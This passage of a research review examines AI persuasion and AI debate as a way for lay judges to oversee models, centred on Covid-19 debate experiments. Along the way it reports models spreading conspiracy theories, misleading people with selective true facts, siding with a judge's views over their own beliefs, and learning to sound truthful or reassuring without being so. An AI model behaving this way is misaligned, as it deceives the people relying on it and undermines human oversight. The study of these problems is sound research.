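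The fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, mostly disobeyed. Told to promote a theory, it usually argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

GPT-4o was much less persuasive in arguing for the theories when it was told to be accurate, partly because it sometimes refused to defend them. But it still raised belief in them a little, and it could mislead people with true statements. A model could do the same with vaccines, for example by listing people who died soon after an injection without saying how many would have died anyway.

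These were conspiracy theories rather than medical claims, although one participant discussed whether the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) used false health advice, including the claim that exercise can completely replace psychotherapy for clinical depression. But its participants read someone else's conversation with an AI, so the AI could not respond to their own doubts.

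People who believed the false arguments weren't necessarily reasoning badly. It makes sense to become more confident when a usually reliable source describes strong evidence. When Gemini 3 Pro promoted a theory, 89% of its claims were false, but participants had no easy way to check a dozen claims during a short conversation. They had also chosen theories they were unsure about. A smoker who hears that smoking is safe has more to defend than they did, and might be even easier to mislead.

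The false beliefs were not hard to correct. The model with its safeguards removed first argued for a theory, and a second conversation then rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But the researchers had also told participants that the first AI had misled them, whereas someone who hears both sides of a debate between two AI systems has to work out which one is wrong.

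## AI debates on Covid-19 claims before lay judges

Companies that train AI systems also want people to be able to tell which answers are wrong, because they train the systems to give answers that people would rate highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches a system to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful.

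Lay people may find this particularly hard in medicine. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians rated some chatbots clearly higher than others, but the lay people liked them all about equally. A company could hire physicians as raters, but this would stop working if its models knew more than the physicians. Researchers call the general problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors "scalable oversight".

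### How debate and consultancy work

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which answer is correct. The judge is often a lay judge, a person without expert knowledge. Only one system can win, so training them to win should make each better at finding the other's mistakes.

In a debate over whether hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital with Covid-19, one AI system might argue that it does, citing a small early study in which patients recovered quickly. The other might reply that large randomised trials found no benefit. A judge who would never have found those trials herself may still notice that the first system has no good answer to them.

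The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which may not always be true. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes arguments so convoluted that an honest debater can't efficiently show the judge where the false step is.

To find out whether the second AI system in a debate helps, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues an assigned answer to a judge. The judge can question the consultant, but nobody argues the other side. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it gets only half the answers right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the everyday decision whether to accept one model's answer. However, ordinary chatbots are wrong less than half the time, and Michael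 and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case.

### Experiments with stories

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a story. Michael and colleagues tried longer debates about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. The human debaters, many from a university debating team, could show the judge short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges did equally well with both procedures.

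*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported more success with AI debaters, with lay judges reaching up to 88% accuracy. Judges became more accurate as debaters got stronger but less accurate as consultants did, because they agreed with stronger consultants more often even when the consultants were wrong.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker AI models as judges. These judges also did better with debate than with consultancy. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was not consistently better than asking the judge the question directly. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) likewise notes that most of the favourable results come from experiments that hid the reference material from the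 judge.

People judging a medical claim often have prior beliefs about it, whereas judges in the story experiments had almost none about the answers because they had never read the stories.

### The Covid-19 experiment

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on people with strong opinions about Covid-19. They surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

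The judges assessed 121 claims whose truth experts had established from scientific articles. One was that homemade cloth masks filter the air less well than surgical masks, and another was that pregnant women with Covid-19 are at greater risk of severe illness. Each session had the following steps:

1. The judge said whether the claim was true or false, and how confident she was from 0 to 100.
2. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite answers for three rounds. In a consultancy, one copy argued an assigned answer for three rounds. The judge could ask questions or raise objections in each round.
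3. The judge answered again, gave her confidence and explained her decision.

The AI systems could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages, but judges had to rely on what the systems told them about these pages. A session took about 11 minutes, and Rahman and colleagues analysed 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows how often judges were right.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
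|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues describe the improvement from debate as 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. These figures are the gaps between accuracy after debate and accuracy after consultancy (71.1% minus 55.9% for mainstream judges). Both groups gained about 7 points from the debates. The gaps differ because mainstream judges became less accurate after consultancies, while sceptics became more accurate.

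The 4.7-point gap for sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). One figure caption gives p < 0.01, but a gap this small could plausibly arise by chance with about 220 sessions of each kind. Rahman and colleagues also tested whether the advantage of debate depended on judges' beliefs, and the result was inconclusive (odds ratio 1.55, 95% interval 0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13). So the experiment does not establish that debate beats consultancy for sceptics, or that it helps them less than other people.

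The overall 10-point gap is statistically significant, but the researchers did not assign judges to the two procedures at random. All 68 judges did consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges also had practice from the consultancies. Their first answers were only about two points more accurate, so they don't seem to have known much more about Covid-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Some of the gap could therefore be due to the choice of judges.

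The sceptics' first answers were almost as accurate as the mainstream judges', which makes the experiment a weaker test of prior beliefs than it seems. Someone who thinks masks are useless can accept that cloth masks are worse than surgical ones. Other claims, such as one about how flying helped bats evolve protection against viruses, had little to do with the beliefs that defined the two groups.

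### Whether judges resisted disagreement

Rahman and colleagues write that judges often resisted when a consultant disagreed with them. If so, most of these judges would probably have kept their first answers. The table shows how many switched to the consultant's answer instead.

| Consultant who disagreed with the judge | All judges | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Consultant right, judge wrong at first | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |
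| Consultant wrong, judge right at first | 50.7% | 60.5% | 39.1% |

Overall, judges changed their answers in about 60% of sessions where the consultant disagreed with them and 14% of those where it agreed. This is hard to reconcile with widespread resistance.

Rahman and colleagues found that judges' accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% when the consultant disagreed with them. Accuracy fell because many judges believed a consultant that was wrong. Most judges were right at first, so a consultant that disagreed with them was usually wrong (in 140 of 223 sessions). Among mainstream judges who were right at first, only 39.5% were still right after a wrong consultant had argued with them. Rahman and colleagues, however, seem to have taken the drop in accuracy as a sign that judges resisted the consultant.

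In 21 sessions, a judge with a wrong answer kept it even though the consultant was right. These judges may have been defensive, or they may have had sensible doubts about sources they couldn't read. But judges were more often too credulous, giving up a right answer because of a wrong consultant in 71 sessions.

The sceptics were corrected about as often as the mainstream judges and misled less often. Perhaps they were more suspicious of confident arguments with many references. The difference is only suggestive, because each figure comes from 40 to 76 sessions, and the same judge could take part in several.

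Debate seems to have helped mainly by keeping judges who were right at first from switching to the wrong answer. The reported percentages imply that these judges ended up wrong in 15% of debates and 31% of consultancies, while judges who were wrong at first ended up right in 45% of debates and 46% of consultancies.

This makes sense because in a debate one of the systems always argues for what the judge already believes. A judge who is right hears what is wrong with the opposing case, but one who is wrong also gets new arguments for her mistake. In Kunda's account, people need such arguments to hold on to a conclusion they like. Debates corrected 33% of judges who were wrong and at least 70% confident, while consultancies corrected 42%, though this difference could be due to chance.

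### Confidence after debates and consultancies

A judge who is wrong does less harm if she knows that she is unsure. To measure this, Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's confidence in her answer, from 0 to 1, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A judge who is 90% confident scores 0.01 when she is right and 0.81 when she is wrong, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

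Judges' average score (lower is better) improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Judges did better than someone who always said 50% only after debates. Even after debates, judges who were more than 80% confident were right less often than they thought.

Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session also became more confident in their wrong answers, by 20 points in consultancies and 10 points in debates.

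### AI judges with human beliefs

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Rahman and colleagues also tried AI judges. They told GPT-4o to judge as if it were a particular participant, giving it that person's age, education, politics and beliefs about Covid-19. These persona judges were right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. The human judges were right in 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona in 69.8%.

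Rahman and colleagues conclude that persona judges could help to supervise advanced AI models. But giving GPT-4o personas did not bring its verdicts closer to those of the people it was imitating. It agreed with them in 66% of debates with a persona and 68% without one. Two judges who were right 70% and 78% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would agree in about 61% of debates. GPT-4o had also presumably learned about Covid-19 in training, so it may have recognised some true claims without needing the arguments. Its accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how sceptical people would respond to a debate.

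More recent results with AI judges are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Researchers remain interested in AI judges because training a model takes far more judgements than people can easily supply. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debate as a way for weak AI judges to produce the training signal.

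### Human judges in 2026

No one seems to have repeated the Covid-19 experiment or tested AI debate on other medical questions with human judges. The most similar study is Carro and colleagues' experiment with people, which covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Claude Opus 4.5 served as debater and consultant. Each participant judged only one session, so practice could not affect the results.

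Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The final gap between the groups is about 9 points, which could be due to chance with so few people. But the changes resemble those in the Covid-19 experiment.

| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
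|---|---:|---:|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

In both experiments, debate corrected no more mistakes than consultancy did, but it misled far fewer people who had been right.

Carro and colleagues' experiment is the better test of whether debate can overcome a false prior belief. Forty-five participants started with a false view of the whole topic, such as that nobody had yet built a working quantum computer. Only 20% of them answered the specific question correctly before the debate, compared with about 60% of the Covid-19 sceptics. Afterwards, 44% were right, as thirteen had switched to the right answer and two to the wrong one. The improvement was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. These participants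 probably had little attachment to their beliefs about quantum computers, and none of the topics threatened their health.

Debate also depends on the judge's ability to ignore things that have nothing to do with the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people AI debates about detective stories and found that changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

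People who rely on a single AI adviser may not notice that it keeps misleading them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss questions about science, logic and probability with an AI model. When students never learned the correct answers, a model that had always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had always argued for the right answer persuaded them 38% of the time. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the misleading model persuaded them 21% of the time and the accurate one 67%. Patients seldom get such quick feedback. If a chatbot talks a woman out of a vaccine, she may stay healthy for years and take this as a sign that the advice was good.

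Jones and colleagues found little sign that true answers were easier to argue for, except when people were already confident. The Covid-19 consultants, by contrast, changed more minds when they were right. Jones and colleagues had chosen questions that people often get wrong, so the false answers may have seemed unusually plausible.

In all these experiments, the AI was set up to be wrong much more often than a good model would be. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, instead told 192 participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. The model, a version of GPT-4, answered 75% of the questions correctly. Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave them no overall advantage. In a second study, people who looked things up online became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

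If a model is right 75% of the time, a person who always believes it will be right 75% of the time too. That is better than Rahman and colleagues' judges did after debates, although the questions were different. As models improve, it will be harder for a lay judge to do better than always believing them, but someone who does that will never catch their mistakes.

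## What health-threat research predicts for lay judges of AI arguments

Rahman and colleagues chose the judges in the Covid-19 experiment for their beliefs, not their personal stake in the answer. A sceptic who loses an argument about how bats resist viruses only has to change her mind, without the added worry about her own lungs that a smoker faces when she loses an argument about smoking.

No one seems to have tested AI debate on judges whose own health, or whose child's health, depends on the answer. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people chose diagnoses with advice from an AI voice, but the patients were invented. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) includes a frightened patient who rejects a diagnosis because of its consequences, asks for a milder explanation, and then cites a trusted person who agrees. But a computer plays the patient,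 and the study tests whether an AI clinician gives in. Any prediction about threatened judges is therefore an inference from research on health threats.

Irving and Askell (2019) raised the general problem of biased judges in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, before AI systems could debate well. They thought debate would amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A biased judge might still reach unbiased verdicts if she adjusts when someone points out her bias, but a judge with too much confirmation bias might accept misleading sources and refuse to hear what is wrong with them. Debaters would learn to exploit this. Debate might work only for judges above some threshold of ability, though Irving and Askell called this an intuition. If people judge evidence differently when it threatens them, the same person could be above the threshold for claims about other people's habits and below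 it for claims about her own.

### Harder questions for the unwelcome side

Suppose Ruth, the smoker who has never managed to quit for longer than a weekend, judges a debate between two AI systems about cutting down. One argues that smoking one cigarette a day instead of twenty removes nearly all of the extra risk of heart disease. The other argues that much of the extra risk remains. The second is right, since between a third and a half of the extra risk remains, but Ruth wants the first to be right.

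Ditto found that people think more about bad news than good, so Ruth will probably put more questions and objections to the second system. This doesn't mean she will judge badly. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people answered a question correctly although the model had got it wrong beforehand. In 40 of them, people had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. If a system were exaggerating the dangers of smoking, Ruth's questions might expose the exaggeration sooner than a non-smoker's would.

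Ruth should be worse at noticing errors in the comforting argument, just as people who got a good test result in Ditto's 1998 experiments cared little whether something else had caused it. If the first system cites a study that followed light smokers for only two years, she may not ask whether that is long enough for heart disease to develop. She would be more likely to ask if the second system relied on such a study.

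Her response is harder to predict when the unwelcome side is right and argues well. She will probably recognise that its evidence is good, but she may still reject that evidence if, as Thagard and Kunda's model assumes, she holds it to a stricter standard.

### When comfort should win a debate

In Kunda's account, Ruth needs a justification to keep a comforting belief. A debate always gives her one, along with a rebuttal. Debate should therefore help her most when a lone consultant would have falsely reassured her, but it may do more harm than good when the consultant would have told her the unwelcome truth.

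The rebuttal should win if it removes Ruth's main reason for feeling safe and she can see that it does. For example, the comforting system might argue that a twentieth of the cigarettes must mean a twentieth of the risk. Its opponent can reply with the measured risk for people who smoke one a day, which leaves little of the argument. The comforting system has a better chance if it gives five separate reasons and its opponent has time to answer only three, or if the dispute is about sources that Ruth can't read.

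*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that when systems took turns, the second speaker had an advantage. If this also applies to threatened human judges, a comforting system that speaks last would leave Ruth with a reassuring argument that nobody has answered. In the same experiments, models tended to prefer the side that suited the judge's assumed opinions over the side they themselves believed. If both systems could choose their sides and knew that Ruth smoked, they might both reassure her.

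A debater may also lose because it doesn't know what is troubling the judge. In an informal debate that Irving and Askell describe, a lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the mistake. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. But Ruth may not say that her real worry is failing to quit again, and then neither system will address it.

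### Accepting the verdict without acting, or refusing to judge

Ruth may decide that the second system won and still smoke twenty cigarettes the next day. Witte's model predicts that she will act on the danger only if she thinks she can, and a debate about heart disease doesn't teach her how to get through a weekend without smoking. The vaccine experiments also suggest that people can reach a correct verdict without becoming more willing to act on it. If these findings carry over, debate will do more to improve threatened judges' answers than to change what they plan to do, unless it also covers the steps they can take.

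Some people at risk may decline to judge the question. This prediction follows from research on information avoidance, but it is the least certain one because perceived threat is not reliably related to avoidance. Refusals are more likely if the judge thinks nothing can be done about the danger. Refusals would also make threatened judges as a group look more open-minded than they are, because researchers would have verdicts only from those willing to listen.

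### Reasons to expect small effects

A personal stake may have only a small effect on how lay judges assess AI arguments. The Oklahoma thesis found no sign of defensiveness about caffeine, and the average effects in self-affirmation research turned out to be much smaller than those in early studies. Threatened judges may also have good reason for doubt, as when a runner whose knees have been healthy for ten years is told that running damages them.

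People also change their minds easily when an AI disagrees with them. Most of the Covid-19 judges did so, and Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that people revised 45.7% of their diagnoses when the AI's spoken explanation of two or three sentences contradicted them, and 1.2% when the AI agreed. The researchers interpret this difference as confirmation bias, but people have no reason to change an answer their adviser agrees with. The confidence results are better evidence of bias, since confidence rose after agreement and barely changed after disagreement. Even this could be reasonable if people who had just switched to the AI's diagnosis were still unsure of it.

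People considering their own health can also be easy to influence. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, a single AI-written message increased people's intention to be screened, and a longer chatbot conversation did not increase it detectably more.

People may even be wary of reassurance from an AI. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarises five studies in which people were less willing to follow medical advice from an AI than from a human. The gap was larger when the advice was that their symptoms needed no care, and health anxiety widened it. This suggests that an anxious judge might question a reassuring AI closely, contrary to the prediction about Ruth. It doesn't show that people believe an AI's bad news more readily than its good news, because the studies compared AI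 with human advisers.

### An experiment with something at stake

To test these predictions, researchers would need claims they already know to be true or false, and participants with different things to lose. For example, they could ask coffee drinkers who never run and runners who never drink coffee to judge claims about both habits.

| | True threat | False threat |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Unfiltered coffee raises cholesterol | Coffee causes pancreatic cancer |
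| Running | Years of endurance training can lead to an irregular heartbeat | Recreational running wears out the knees |

Each claim threatens one group and not the other. If runners were better at judging evidence, they would judge claims about both habits more accurately. If personal stake matters, each group should be more reluctant to accept claims that threaten its own habit. A computer would choose at random whether a judge hears a debate or a consultancy about each claim, and which answer the consultant defends. A real study would need many claims of each kind, in case one is unusual.

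The groups would still differ in what they know about their habits. Researchers should record beforehand how likely each judge thinks a claim is to be true, but they could also vary the threat at random. They could tell half of the judges that a simple precaution will remove the danger if the claim is true. This should make threatened judges less defensive. It may also hint that the claim is true, but the hint should influence unthreatened judges as well, so the researchers could subtract its effect.

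Irving and Askell list further requirements for such experiments. The wrong answer must be plausible, the debaters must know more than the judge, and the judge must be able to check at least some facts. The debaters should also be good at winning, because honesty looks more persuasive than it is when the dishonest debater argues badly. Some AI models may refuse to argue for a false health claim, much as GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote conspiracy theories.

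Researchers could test whether threatened judges miss flaws in welcome arguments by planting one error in each side's case and seeing who notices it. They could also count the questions judges ask each side, let judges skip a claim without losing pay, and ask judges what they intend to do. To see whether coffee drinkers act on a verdict, they could offer free paper coffee filters, which remove most of the substances that raise cholesterol. At the end, they would have to tell everyone which claims were true.

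The experiment would need about 700 people, roughly ten times as many as in the Covid-19 experiment, if everyone judged four claims. That would give about 350 judgements for each of the eight combinations of stake, truth and procedure, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 60% accuracy. Showing that debate narrows the gap between threatened and unthreatened judges would take even more people.

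### Why the experiment needs enough true threats

Suppose Tom rejects every threatening claim about his health, while Maya considers the arguments and correctly judges 75% of the true claims and 75% of the false ones. The table shows how many of 100 claims each would judge correctly.

| True threats among the 100 claims | Tom | Maya |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 80 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 80 | 20 | 75 |

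When only 20 of the threats are true, Tom scores higher than Maya without listening to anyone, though he misses all 20. If missing a true threat does five times as much harm as believing a false one, his mistakes do 100 units of harm. Maya misses five true threats and believes 20 false ones, so her mistakes do 45. A researcher who reported only overall accuracy would conclude that Tom was the better judge.

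Tom's habit might work fairly well for newspaper stories about coffee, but it would be dangerous for letters from his doctor. Researchers should therefore use about equal numbers of true and false threats and report accuracy separately for each.

If a company trained AI systems on the verdicts of judges like Tom, the system that reassured the judge would win every debate, so both systems would learn to reassure people whether or not they were in danger.

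### Choosing judges and preparing them

A company could avoid some of these problems by choosing judges with nothing at stake. But such judges may believe a warning too easily, as the women who didn't drink coffee may have done in the caffeine experiments. Some may even have a stake in believing the warning, such as a person who gave up alcohol and would like to hear that it was worth it. Irving and Askell warn that any method of selecting good judges could introduce its own bias. For some questions, such as whether air pollution causes dementia, it would be hard to find anyone with no stake. And selection can't help Ruth when she asks a chatbot about her own smoking, because she is then the only judge.

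Another possibility is to mix judges with and without a stake. Suppose those without one are right about 70% of both true and false threats, while threatened judges are right about 50% of the true threats and 80% of the false ones. If three judges vote and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right this often:

| Panel | True threats | False threats |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three without a stake | 78% | 78% |
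| Two without a stake, one threatened | 70% | 83% |
| Three threatened | 50% | 90% |

With these figures, adding a threatened judge helps the panel reject false alarms but makes it miss more real dangers. Threatened judges probably also make some of the same mistakes, because they want the same answers to be true. Voting would then correct fewer of their errors than the table implies.

Carro and colleagues found that voting helped when people had no personal stake. When they combined answers within small groups and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before a debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Weighting by confidence might work less well with threatened judges if hearing an AI agree with them makes them surer of a comforting answer. *Cognitive Science*, a research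 agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists both confidence weighting and discussion among judges as open questions.

Discussion could also make a panel worse. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of three copies of the same AI model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. If people behave similarly, two smokers might talk a non-smoker out of a correct verdict about smoking.

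Self-affirmation before judging might make people like Ruth fairer to the unwelcome side. It might also help them reject exaggerated threats, as it seems to have done for the more active teenagers that Good and colleagues studied. But it could make them too ready to believe a false threat that looks well supported.

*Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate* (Hanel, Roy and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of self-affirmation with 303 people who discussed university tuition fees in small groups. Linguists who didn't know who had done the exercise rated the affirmed participants' behaviour as humbler, for instance in how they interrupted others or yielded their turn. But affirmation didn't change how persuasive participants found strong and weak arguments. So it might make judges more courteous to an unwelcome debater without making their verdicts more accurate. To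 justify using it, researchers would have to show that affirmed judges recognise more true threats without believing more false ones.
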